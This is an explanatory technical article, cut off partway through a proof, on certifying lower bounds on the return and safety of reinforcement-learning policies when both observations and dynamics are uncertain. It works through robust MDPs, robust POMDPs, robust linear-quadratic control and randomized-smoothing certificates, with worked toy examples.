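# Certifying returns and safety when observations and dynamics are both uncertain

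## What does it mean to certify a return when observations and dynamics can both be wrong?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the program observes into an action. Once in use, a policy can fail because its sensors are inaccurate or because the world responds to its actions differently than the training environment did.

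A certificate is a proof that holds for every disturbance in a stated set. It either gives a lower bound on the policy's total reward or shows that the system never enters a dangerous state. Most reward certificates for learned policies cover wrong observations but assume that the dynamics are the same as in training. Robust planning, an older field, usually covers wrong dynamics but assumes that the observations are correct. Whether one proof can cover both depends first on what it would have to prove.

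### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of rewards over one episode. If there is a discount factor γ below 1, the reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The horizon H is the number of steps a certificate covers.

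Many theoretical results concern endless episodes, while most certificates cover a finite horizon. This difference is manageable when the discount factor γ is below 1. If no reward exceeds r in size, ignoring rewards after step H changes the expected return by at most r·γᴴ/(1−γ), as Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an introduction to planning with uncertain transitions. At γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, this is about 0.004r.

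Suppose a robot stands 1 m from the edge of a loading platform. At each step, its camera estimates the distance to the edge, and the policy commands a forward move of half that distance. The episode ends after two steps. The robot earns 10 if it is still on the platform and within 0.5 m of the edge, where it can reach a parcel, and 0 otherwise. With a perfect camera and good grip, it stops 0.5 m from the edge after the first step and 0.25 m after the second, so its return is 10.

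### Errors in what the policy sees, errors in how the world responds

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual formal model for camera errors of this kind, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An imaginary opponent, the observation adversary ν, shows the policy a state ν(s) from an allowed set B(s) in place of the true state s. The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the environment moves on from s. The opponent may stand for a real attacker or for the worst sensor noise that could occur. For the robot, suppose the camera can err by up to 0.2 m in either direction.

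Such errors can sharply reduce a policy's return, and ordinary testing can miss this. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and measured an average return of 3,081. Random observation noise lowered it only to 2,923. One attack within the same limit lowered it to 1,763, and the strongest of the six they tried lowered it to 79. An attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad, so a certificate is needed to show that it is no worse.

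The second kind of error is in P itself. A transition uncertainty set U contains all the transition probabilities that the environment is allowed to have. Grand-Clément's example is a set of tables P that differ from an estimate by at most some margin in every entry. When the physics is roughly known, U can instead be defined by a range of values for a physical parameter such as mass or friction, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes. Suppose the platform's grip is unknown, so the robot slides g times as far as the policy commanded, where g is between 1 and 1.5.

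Both problems go by the name "robust reinforcement learning", and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) contains an explicit warning against confusing them. The difference matters most for smoothness. A policy is smooth if a small change in its input makes only a small change in its action. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with P fixed, the expected return lost to the worst observation adversary is at most

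α × the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all s and all ŝ in B(s).

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The constant α equals 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest reward r, which makes the bound loose. At γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800r, but two expected returns can never differ by more than 200r. The bound is therefore informative only if the errors shift the action probabilities by about one percentage point or less. It is still true that the return hardly changes if the actions hardly change.

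This argument does not cover grip, which takes effect after the policy has chosen its action. A policy that commands 0.4 m at each step whatever the camera shows is as smooth as possible, and no camera error can affect it. On a good floor it ends 0.2 m from the edge and earns 10, but at g = 1.5 it travels 1.2 m and falls off. With an accurate camera, the original half-distance policy does not fall off at the same g. It stops 0.25 m from the edge and then about 0.06 m from it. It avoids the fall because it adjusts each command to the camera reading, which also exposes it to camera errors. Protecting a policy against one kind of error can therefore leave it more exposed to the other.

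### The joint worst case

Putting the two definitions together gives the quantity that a joint certificate has to bound:

J(π) = min over P in U, and over ν with ν(s) in B(s), of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], summed over H steps,

where the policy draws each action from π(· | ν(s)) and the next state follows P(· | s, a) from the true state s. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum where no single worst choice exists.) The formula combines published definitions and is not a quotation from either source. A close relative is the robust partially observable decision process, which joins uncertain transitions to incomplete observation. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also allow an attacker to act on any part of the process, from the observations to the transitions, but they use the attacks to train policies and do not certify the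 result.

The platform shows why two separate certificates do not add up to a joint one. These figures are calculations for the invented example:

| Allowed errors | Distance from edge after two steps | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 m | 10 |
| Camera only, up to 0.2 m | 0.10 to 0.40 m | 10 |
| Grip only, g from 1 to 1.5 | 0.06 to 0.25 m | 10 |
| Both | as far as 0.125 m past the edge | 0 |

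In the last case the camera first shows 1.2 m instead of 1 m. The policy commands 0.6 m, and the robot slides 0.9 m, stopping 0.1 m from the edge. The camera now shows 0.3 m, so the policy commands 0.15 m and the robot slides 0.225 m, past the edge. Separate proofs that the return is 10 under camera errors alone and under poor grip alone would both be correct, but neither would cover this case, where both occur. If B(s) includes the true state and U includes the training dynamics, the joint worst-case return is never higher than either separate one.

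A return certificate must prove that J(π) is at least some number L. It need not compute J(π) exactly, which is often infeasible, but L must be high enough to be useful. In the example, L = 0 is valid for every policy but useless. A safety certificate must prove that no allowed trajectory enters an unsafe set, which here is the region beyond the edge. One way to do this is to enclose the reachable set, meaning all states the system can occupy at a given step. If the noise in the dynamics is unbounded, as Gaussian noise is, such a proof is usually impossible, and the certificate must instead bound the probability of entering the unsafe set.

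Either kind of proof covers only the steps within its horizon. With camera errors alone, the robot is safe for two steps, but a third could take it from 0.1 m before the edge to 0.05 m past it.

### Why published guarantees are hard to compare

Certificates that sound alike often guarantee different things. For example, the perturbation budget, which limits the size of the observation errors, can apply to each step or to the whole episode. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) allows an error of size ε at every step. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) requires the total error over the episode, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, to stay below B, and lets the adversary distribute that error across steps in whatever way does most harm. An error of size ε at each of H steps gives a total of ε√H, so over 100 steps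 a whole-episode budget of 0.2 m covers a constant error of only 2 cm per step. The robot on the platform, with g anywhere from 1 to 1.5, is safe if each camera error stays below about 6.7 cm, or if the whole-episode total stays below about 8.1 cm.

What the adversary knows also matters. Zhang and colleagues assume that each false observation depends only on the current state. Kumar and colleagues consider a stronger adversary, whose false observations can depend on everything that has happened so far. The same issue arises for dynamics, where the environment may choose its transition table P once or choose a new one at every step. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example in which the system earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. An opponent who can switch between tables can keep it moving forever, so the return is 0. If the opponent must commit to one table, the return at γ = 0.9 is,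 by a short calculation, at least 4.99 out of a possible 10.

Even the order of moves within a step can change the worst-case expected reward. In an example from the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), this reward is 55 if the environment can choose the transition probabilities in response to the action and 75 if it cannot. Rectangularity, the related assumption that the environment can choose the worst transition probabilities separately for each state and action, largely determines whether exact computation is possible.

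Some certificates take the worst case over observations but treat the dynamics as random and average over them. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives a two-step example. The state starts at 1, the action equals the observed state, the reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is that same sum plus standard Gaussian noise. Without observation errors, the expected return is 6. With errors of up to 0.5, the paper certifies an expected return of at least 4. This bound is correct, but it applies only to the average. Against the worst adversary, the return is 4 + 2e, where e is the noise, so half of all episodes return less than 4, and the return has no finite lower bound.

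A certificate can also target other quantities. Wu and colleagues distinguish bounds on the expected return, a percentile of the return, and its absolute minimum. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, bound an exponential utility, (1/β) log E[exp(β × return)] with β below 0, which penalises variation in the return. At β = −1, the distribution 4 + 2e has a utility of 2.

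A certificate built from samples holds only with some probability. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) run a smoothed policy, which adds random noise to each observation before acting, and infer a return bound from the sampled returns. The bound holds with probability 1 − α over the sampling. Before accounting for an adversary, they allow for an error of √(ln(2/α)/2m) in the estimated probability of reaching each level of return, where m is the number of runs. For 1,000 runs and α = 0.05, this is about 4.3 percentage points. Uncertainty sets built from data can also miss the truth. Grand-Clément notes that the worst-case return over U is a valid bound for the real environment with at least the probability that U contains the real P. A joint certificate built from samples would be subject to both kinds of failure. If the return bound fails with probability at most 5%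 and U misses the real P with probability at most 5%, the joint certificate holds with probability at least 90%.

| Certificate | Limit on observation errors | Dynamics | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Whole episode | One fixed environment | Expected return |
| Wu and colleagues | Each step | One fixed environment | Expectation, percentile or minimum |
| Yang and colleagues | Each step | One fixed environment, learned with bounded error | Expected return |
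| Wang and colleagues | Whole episode | One fixed environment | Expected return |
| Li, Panda and Xiang | Whole episode | One fixed environment | Exponential utility |

### Unchanged actions and unchanged returns

With fixed dynamics, checking actions one at a time is enough to certify the return if no allowed observation error changes the policy's action in any state it visits, because the episode then unfolds as it would have without errors. If an error changes even one action, it can lead to states that the original run never visited and the checks did not cover. Following every branch soon takes a lot of computation, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps already make over a million sequences.

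A failed check also gives little information about the harm done. Kumar and colleagues use the example of the video game Pong, where a wrong move matters a great deal when the ball is close to the paddle and hardly at all when it is moving away. A certificate that requires unchanged actions treats both mistakes alike, so Kumar and colleagues bound the total reward directly and let some actions change. Schott and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent can recover from badly corrupted observations on open ground but not halfway across a narrow bridge.

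The shortcut is not valid when the dynamics are uncertain, even if every check succeeds. The policy that always commands 0.4 m passes the action test in every state and for camera errors of any size, but it still drives off the edge of a slippery platform.

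## When can the worst case over both be computed exactly?

For a small model and a fixed policy, the worst case over both observations and dynamics takes only a short calculation. False observations may change the policy's actions, but the calculation includes every action they could cause. It requires a lot of computation, and is sometimes impossible, when one unknown quantity affects many states at once or when the policy still has to be chosen.

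### A recursion over both kinds of error

Suppose that a model has few enough states, actions and observations to list, and that the policy is memoryless, meaning that its action probabilities π(a | o) depend only on the current observation o. In state s, the observation adversary can show any o in B(s). Once the policy has acted, the environment can use any transition probabilities p in a set U(s,a), regardless of what it does for other states and actions. Let V(s) be the lowest expected discounted return that the adversary and the environment can force from state s onwards. Then

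V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) · [ r(s,a) + γ · min over p in U(s,a) of Σₛ′ p(s′)V(s′) ].

For each action, the inner minimum picks the transition probabilities that lead to the worst states. The sum averages these minimums over the actions the policy might take given observation o, and the outer minimum picks the observation with the lowest average.

The equation can be solved for V by iteration, starting with V = 0 in every state. Each sweep computes the right-hand side from the current V and uses the result as the new V. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their averages under the same probabilities also differ by at most d, and so do the minima of those averages over the same options. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γd, so repeated sweeps approach a single solution. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, 66 sweeps bring every value within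 0.01 of it. The result of sweep n is also the worst-case return over n steps, so H sweeps are enough for a horizon of H steps, even without discounting.

The solution is exact because it gives one worst observation for each state and one worst p for each state and action, and an opponent who makes these choices at every step forces exactly V(s). In the discounted problem, the opponent could do no more harm by remembering the whole episode or changing the transition probabilities from step to step. If each U(s,a) has finitely many corners, a linear program gives the same values without iteration, and its size grows only with the total number of observations and corners.

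The parts of this recursion have been published. Zhang and colleagues proved the version with known dynamics, where only the observation varies. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) applies the same idea to several agents, showing that the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process once their policies are fixed. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) reduces policy evaluation under uncertain transitions to a decision process for the environment. According to *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), iteration converges when the minimum is taken over rewards and transitions together. That form covers the joint problem, since each false observation changes a state's average reward and its average transition probabilities. Literature searches found no paper that states the joint recursion,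 so it is a derivation from these results and not a published theorem.

### A vehicle beside a ditch

An invented example shows how the two errors combine. A vehicle is at the centre of a road, at its edge, or in a ditch that it can never leave. It earns 1 for every step outside the ditch, and γ = 0.9. It has two actions, "keep" and "correct".

| State and action | Usual outcome | Worst allowed outcome |
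|---|---|---|
| Centre, keep | Drifts to the edge with probability 0.1, otherwise stays | Drifts with probability 0.3 |
| Centre, correct | Stays at the centre | The same |
| Edge, keep | Falls into the ditch with probability 0.5, otherwise stays at the edge | Falls with probability 0.7 |
| Edge, correct | Returns to the centre | The same |

The policy chooses the action "keep" when it observes the centre and "correct" when it observes the edge. The adversary may swap these two observations at any step.

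With both errors allowed, the adversary shows the centre whenever the vehicle is at the edge. The policy then keeps, and the vehicle stays out of the ditch with probability only 0.3, so V(edge) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × V(edge) = 1.37. At the centre, the adversary does best by showing the true state, because the policy then keeps and the vehicle can drift. Therefore V(centre) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.7 × V(centre) + 0.3 × 1.37] = 3.70. Starting from 0, the first four sweeps give values of 1, 1.90, 2.54 and 2.96 for V(centre).

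| Allowed errors | Value at the edge | Value at the centre | Loss at the centre | Chance of staying out of the ditch for ten steps, from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Dynamics only | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Observations only | 1.82 | 6.12 | 3.88 | 44% |
| Both | 1.37 | 3.70 | 6.30 | 5% |

Uncertain dynamics alone cause no loss, because the policy never keeps at the edge and so the probability of 0.7 never applies. False observations make the policy keep there, and the probability then applies. As on the loading platform, the separate losses do not add up to the joint loss. Subtracting both from 10 gives 6.12, but the true worst case is 3.70.

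The last column comes from the same recursion with the reward replaced by the chance of avoiding the ditch. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) similarly shows that, under observation attacks alone, repeated evaluation converges for a safety cost as well as for the reward.

The recursion evaluates a policy but does not improve it. In this example a better policy is easy to find. A vehicle that corrects at every step never leaves the centre and earns 10 whatever the adversary and the environment do.

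### What rectangularity assumes

The inner minimum relies on rectangularity. Suilen and colleagues call an uncertainty set (s,a)-rectangular if it is the product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair. Knowing the true probabilities for one pair then tells us nothing about those for another. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains that the search for the worst transition table therefore splits into small local searches.

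For a fixed policy, a weaker condition is enough. The probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, provided that they are set before the policy draws its action. The inner minimum then moves outside the sum, and the convergence argument still holds.

Real uncertainty is often not rectangular, because one unknown quantity affects many states. Suppose the tyre pressure controls both risks in the ditch example. At one extreme the vehicle drifts from the centre with probability 0.1 and falls from the edge with probability 0.7. At the other extreme these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, and in between they change in proportion. The worst pressure is the second extreme, where the return with swapped observations is 4.03. The recursion still gives 3.70, because it combines a drift probability of 0.3 with a fall probability of 0.7, which no tyre pressure produces.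 Its result is still a valid certificate, but it is no longer exact.

With one parameter and three states, the true worst case can be found by hand. *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) notes that the problem is intractable for general uncertainty sets, but identifies an exception. An efficient algorithm finds the best robust policy if the transition probabilities are a linear function of a smaller table of uncertain factors and the set of factors meets a further condition.

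For a fixed policy, the worst case can also be computed exactly when the true model is one of a short list of complete models and stays the same throughout the episode. One can run the observation adversary's recursion once for each model and take the lowest result, which is exact even if the models differ everywhere. This becomes impractical when the list comes from combining many unknowns, since ten unknowns with ten possible values each make ten billion models.

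The limit on observation errors must be similarly independent across steps, so that what the adversary shows now does not restrict what it can show later. A per-step budget meets this condition. Under a whole-episode budget, each error leaves less for later steps, but the recursion can track the remaining budget as part of the state. In the ditch example with both errors, the return from the centre is 5.40 if the adversary may swap the observations once in an episode, 4.16 if it may swap them twice, and 3.70 if there is no limit. If the budget is measured in metres, the remaining amount can take any value, so a finite table can only approximate it.

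### Policies with memory and uncertain sensors

A memoryless policy reacts only to its latest observation. The usual model for policies that also use earlier observations is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Each state produces observations with known probabilities, and the policy chooses actions based on the whole observation history. A robust POMDP replaces the known probabilities of transitions, observations or both with uncertainty sets. An adversary who can show anything in B(s) is the extreme case in which the uncertainty set for observations in state s contains every probability distribution over B(s).

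Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) show in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that one can rewrite any robust POMDP with uncertain observations as one in which each state produces a single, certain observation, so uncertain observations do not need a separate theory. The natural way to do this is to include the observation in the state. In the ditch example, "at the edge, camera shows the centre" and "at the edge, camera shows the edge" become two different states. The probability of entering the first is the probability of reaching the edge multiplied by the probability of a false reading there. This moves all the uncertainty into the transitions but makes the state space larger.

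The rewriting can destroy rectangularity. If a camera has one fixed but unknown error rate at the edge, that rate appears in every transition that leads to the edge. Treating these transitions as independent lets the error rate depend on where the vehicle came from and what it did there, so the result can again be too low.

The recursion can also easily include a fixed policy's memory, as long as that memory is finite. A finite-state controller is a policy with a finite set of memory nodes. It chooses an action based on the current node and observation, then moves to another node. The recursion applies to pairs of a state and a node. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) evaluates such controllers exactly in this way. Because its model can incorporate uncertain observations, it is the closest published method to the joint recursion.

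It differs from the problem here in two ways. Its objective is the expected cost of reaching a goal, not a discounted return. Its uncertainty sets are intervals whose lower ends must be above zero, which excludes an adversary who can always show a false observation. In the ditch example, an adversary who must give each of the two observations a probability of at least 1% can reduce the return from the centre to no less than 3.75. That would be slightly too high to guarantee against an adversary without this restriction.

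When the policy has memory, it also matters whether the environment chooses its probabilities once or again at every step. Bovy and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that drifts with a constant probability if a blade is dented and with a changing one in wind. The two assumptions give the same value in fully observed models with (s,a)-rectangular sets. They may give different values in partially observed models, because the policy's behaviour depends on its history and the environment can exploit this. In one example from Bovy and colleagues, the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ if the environment must choose once at the start and 65½ if it can choose again. Evaluation on pairs of states and nodes lets the environment choose again each time, so it is exact for wind but may give too low a value for the dented blade.

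In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) start with a finite-state controller and a required return, and compute how far the observation probabilities can deviate before the return falls below the requirement. The worst-case return never rises as the allowed deviation grows, so repeatedly halving the search interval finds the limit. If the deviations may depend on the history, considering only those that depend on the controller's current node is enough to find the worst case, and the computation takes polynomial time. If the deviations must stay fixed, as with one miscalibrated camera, the time can grow exponentially. The implementations handled problems with tens of thousands of states.

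Their method assumes that the transition probabilities are correct, and this assumption matters a good deal in the ditch example. Suppose the return from the centre must be at least 7. With the usual dynamics, the policy tolerates a false reading in up to 78% of the steps at which the vehicle is at the edge. When the dynamics are also uncertain, the joint recursion gives a limit of 30%.

### Why choosing the policy is harder

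Finding the best policy is a different problem from evaluating a given one, because the adversary's best response changes whenever the policy does. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that an optimal policy that depends only on the current observation does not always exist. Uncertain transitions can have a similar effect. Grand-Clément gives an example with only two transition tables, where an adversary tries to guess the action and block it. The best policy in that example must choose actions at random, with probabilities that vary between periods.

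A robust POMDP is in effect a game between the policy's designer and the environment, in which neither may see the full state. Bovy and colleagues formalized this by converting robust POMDPs into partially observable stochastic games, a standard model from game theory, and used the conversion to prove that an optimal guaranteed value exists for every finite horizon. Whether the same kind of equilibrium exists for infinite-horizon discounted problems remained open.

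The conversion also works in the other direction. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) proved the equivalence for safety and other logical requirements in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, and Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) proved it for returns in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*. The construction splits each step in two. The agent chooses an action, and then the opponent chooses a corner of the uncertainty set for that state and action. By choosing corners at random, the opponent can produce every point between them. The construction preserves the whole probability distribution of the return, up to a constant factor, so the result also applies to risk measures such as exponential utility.

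The equivalence lets us apply results about games to robust POMDPs. It holds when the uncertainty sets are (s,a)-rectangular, each set is a polytope (a flat-sided shape) with a finite list of corners, and the environment can choose again at every step. The table shows how hard it is, under these conditions, to decide what the best policy can guarantee. The fully observed finite-horizon entry follows from ordinary backward calculation, and the others come from the two papers.

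| What the best policy must guarantee | State fully observed | State partially observed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return over a finite horizon | One backward sweep for each step | Decidable, but PSPACE-hard |
| Expected discounted return, endless | At least as hard as simple stochastic games | Approximable to any precision, but no algorithm can always decide whether it exceeds a threshold |
| Expected total return, endless | At least as hard as simple stochastic games | Undecidable |
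| Certain avoidance of unsafe states | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Avoidance with at least a given probability | In NP and coNP | Undecidable |

A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers generally believe that such problems can take exponential time. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably needs exponential time in the worst case. No algorithm correctly answers every case of an undecidable problem. Simple stochastic games are two-player games of chance with full information, and no polynomial-time algorithm for them was known in October 2026.

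Some of this difficulty comes from partial observation alone, since the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-hard even when every probability is known. None of these results applies to evaluating a fixed finite-state controller under the same conditions, so a policy can be certified with little computation even if nobody could have proved it optimal.

The problem is better understood when the environment is one of finitely many POMDPs and stays the same throughout. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) studied models that may differ in their transitions, observations and rewards all at once. They proved that any such problem can be converted into one where only transitions and rewards differ, or only observations and rewards differ, without changing the optimal policies. Uncertainty about the sensors can therefore be recast as uncertainty about the dynamics, and vice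 versa.

Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that this version is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon, the same class as for a single known POMDP. But the extra uncertainty changes what a good policy looks like. In their example with two possible environments and a single decision, two of the actions are each best in one environment, and choosing between them by a coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. A coin toss between two other actions, neither of which is best in either environment, guarantees 0.75. In general, with n environments, a random mixture of at most n deterministic policies is enough. Their practical algorithm was significantly faster than the one Bovy and colleagues published the year before.

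Other solvers give up optimality but still compute each controller's worst-case value exactly. Galesloot and colleagues train a recurrent neural network on one POMDP from the uncertainty set, extract a finite-state controller from it, find the POMDP on which this controller does worst, and train on that one next. The network is not guaranteed to improve from round to round, but on four benchmarks the method was competitive with the best earlier solver and sometimes better. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) takes a similar approach to large finite families of POMDPs, and *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses deep reinforcement learning to find the controllers. In both, the certificate comes from checking the finished controller against the whole family, so its validity does not depend on how well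 the training went.

All these methods need a finite table of states, so neural policies that act on continuous states usually require other techniques.

### Linear systems with quadratic costs

There is one well-known class with continuous states where an exact answer exists even for the best policy. The state x, the control u and the observation y follow

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ and yₜ = Cxₜ + vₜ,

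where w is process noise, which disturbs the dynamics, and v is measurement noise, which disturbs the observations. The matrices A, B and C are known and may change over time. The cost is a sum of squared states and controls with given weights, and the designer wants the expected cost to be low. When all noise is Gaussian with known variances, this is linear quadratic Gaussian control, or LQG. Its solution dates from the 1960s. A Kalman filter estimates the state from the observations so far, and the control is a fixed linear function of the estimate.

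Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, dropped the assumption that the noise distributions are known. The process noise and measurement noise can each have any distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of a Gaussian reference. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square change in values that turns one distribution into the other. For example, two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2 are a distance of 1 apart. Many of the allowed distributions are not Gaussian.

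They proved that a linear policy still minimizes the worst-case cost over the set, even when non-linear policies are allowed. The proof bounds this cost from above by restricting the designer to linear policies and giving the adversary a slightly larger set. It bounds the cost from below by restricting the adversary to Gaussian noise and letting the designer respond to it. The two bounds are equal, so the worst noise is Gaussian and the best response to it is linear. The resulting algorithm repeatedly solves ordinary LQG problems. A year earlier, Hakobyan and Yang (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control of Partially Observable Linear Systems*, had only an approximate solution, in which the process noise was uncertain but the measurement noise was Gaussian with known variance.

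For a fixed linear policy, the two kinds of error do not reinforce each other as they do in the ditch example. Schöbi, Lanzetti and colleagues write the expected cost of such a policy as a sum of separate terms for the starting state, the process noise and the measurement noise (*Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions*, 2024). The worst-case expected cost is therefore the sum of the terms' worst cases. The calculation below checks this on their two-step example, using the policy that is optimal when the noise distribution can change between steps. The reference noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The process noise may lie at a distance of up to 5 from it, and the measurement noise up to 1.

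| Uncertain noise | Worst-case expected cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 0 |
| Process only | 403.4 | 385.0 |
| Measurement only | 40.5 | 22.1 |
| Both | 425.5 | 407.1 |

The increases add up exactly because the noise terms are independent of each other and have zero mean, so the cross terms in the expected cost vanish. An observation adversary who looks at the state before choosing an error violates both of these strong assumptions. Schöbi and colleagues found that the balance between designer and adversary can break down if the noise is allowed to have a non-zero mean.

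They studied noise whose distribution is unknown but the same at every step. The optimal policy is again linear, but it differs from the earlier one. In the example, the worst-case cost falls from 425 to 372, because the noise can no longer push in one direction at the first step and in another at the second. Under the same noise, the earlier, more cautious policy would have a worst-case cost of 391. In more than 6,000 simulated settings of an inverted pendulum, the robust controller avoided the worst results of an ordinary LQG controller, although the ordinary one sometimes did better when its noise model was accurate. The simulated pendulum is non-linear, so the theorem does not cover these results.

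A much older result shows how much depends on knowing the matrices. A linear quadratic regulator that sees the exact state has guaranteed stability margins, meaning that it keeps the system stable even if the actuators are considerably stronger or weaker than the design assumed. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle published a counterexample to the idea that LQG controllers inherit such margins. His system runs in continuous time:

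dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u, plus noise,

and the sensor shows only x₁, with noise. The number m is the true strength of the actuator, and the design assumes m = 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and process noise of intensity σ enters both states equally, while the measurement noise has intensity 1.

Suppose q and σ are both 60. The standard formulas then give the regulator and the filter a gain of 10 each. With the exact state, this regulator keeps the system stable for every m above 0.2. With the filter, the system is unstable as soon as m exceeds 1.01, so an actuator slightly more than 1% too strong destabilizes it. In general, the upper limit on m is at most 1 + 1/(f·d), where f and d are the two gains. Larger q and σ raise the gains and bring this limit arbitrarily close to 1, so no margin holds for all LQG controllers. Taşkesen and colleagues mention the loss of these guarantees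 as a reason later research turned to controllers that withstand worst-case disturbances.

Uncertain noise distributions do not cover this kind of error. A wrong m adds a force of (m − 1)u, which depends on the controller's commands and therefore on its past observations. The theorem requires noise that is independent of both. The robot's unknown grip on the loading platform causes the same type of error, since it multiplies each command by g.

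## What do return certificates against corrupted observations prove?

Most return certificates for neural policies rely on random noise that the policy adds to its own observations. They prove that the return stays above a stated value for every allowed observation error, provided the environment behaves as it did when the policy was tested. Unlike the recursion in the previous section, they don't need a table of states, and most don't need access to the network's internals. They can therefore cover policies that act on images.

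### How added noise leads to a guarantee

A smoothed policy adds fresh Gaussian noise δ, with standard deviation σ, to every number in its observation o and acts on the result:

π̄(· | o) = π(· | o + δ).

Suppose an adversary shifts one observed number, o, by B. A policy without noise might respond to even a tiny shift with a completely different action. A smoothed policy receives a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on o without an attack and on o + B with one. If B is small compared with σ, the two curves overlap heavily, so an outcome that is very likely without the attack must remain fairly likely under it. This technique, randomized smoothing, comes from image classification.

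The noise forces the policy to act on worse observations, so designers usually train the policy with the same noise. A larger σ extends the guarantee to larger errors but tends to lower the return when there is no adversary. Below, "clean" describes episodes with smoothing noise but no adversary.

Suppose the robot on the loading platform adds noise with σ = 10 cm to each camera reading. Direct calculation shows that on a good floor it still earns its reward of 10 in more than 99.99% of clean episodes.

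In CROP, Wu and colleagues treat the return as a function of the whole list of observation errors, one for each step. This function can jump, but its average over the noise cannot. Per unit of total error, the average return falls by at most

L = √(2/π) × (J_max − J_min)/σ,

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. A limit of ε per step allows a total of ε√H, so the expected return under attack is at least the clean expected return minus Lε√H. Once ε√H exceeds about 1.25σ, this loss is larger than the whole range of returns and the bound is worthless. If ε is a tenth of σ, that happens after 157 steps. For the robot, with a total camera error of up to 10 cm, the certified return is only 2.0.

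A second CROP certificate bounds a percentile of the return and does not need L. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The p-th percentile under attack is at least the p′-th percentile of the clean returns, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

For example, if ε√H = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the clean returns. In tests on the Atari games Pong and Freeway, this bound was much tighter than the bound on the expected return.

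Both proofs assume the adversary fixes the list of errors in advance, but a real attacker can watch what the agent does and respond.

### An adversary that adapts

An agent's first action may reveal its first noisy observation, and the adversary can then use that information to choose the second error. The two noisy observations together no longer follow a shifted bell curve, so the simple overlap argument fails. Kumar and colleagues solved this problem in 2021 with a theorem that covers any adversary who stays within a whole-episode budget of B, even one who reacts to everything that has happened so far.

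Let p be the probability that the return of the smoothed policy reaches some threshold in a clean episode. Under any such attack, the theorem states,

P(return reaches the threshold) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

| Clean probability p | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 50% | 31% | 16% | 2% |

The number of steps does not appear in the formula and matters only through B.

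The proof takes away the adversary's options one at a time:

1. Random choices do not help the adversary. For any randomized attack, some deterministic attack does at least as much harm.
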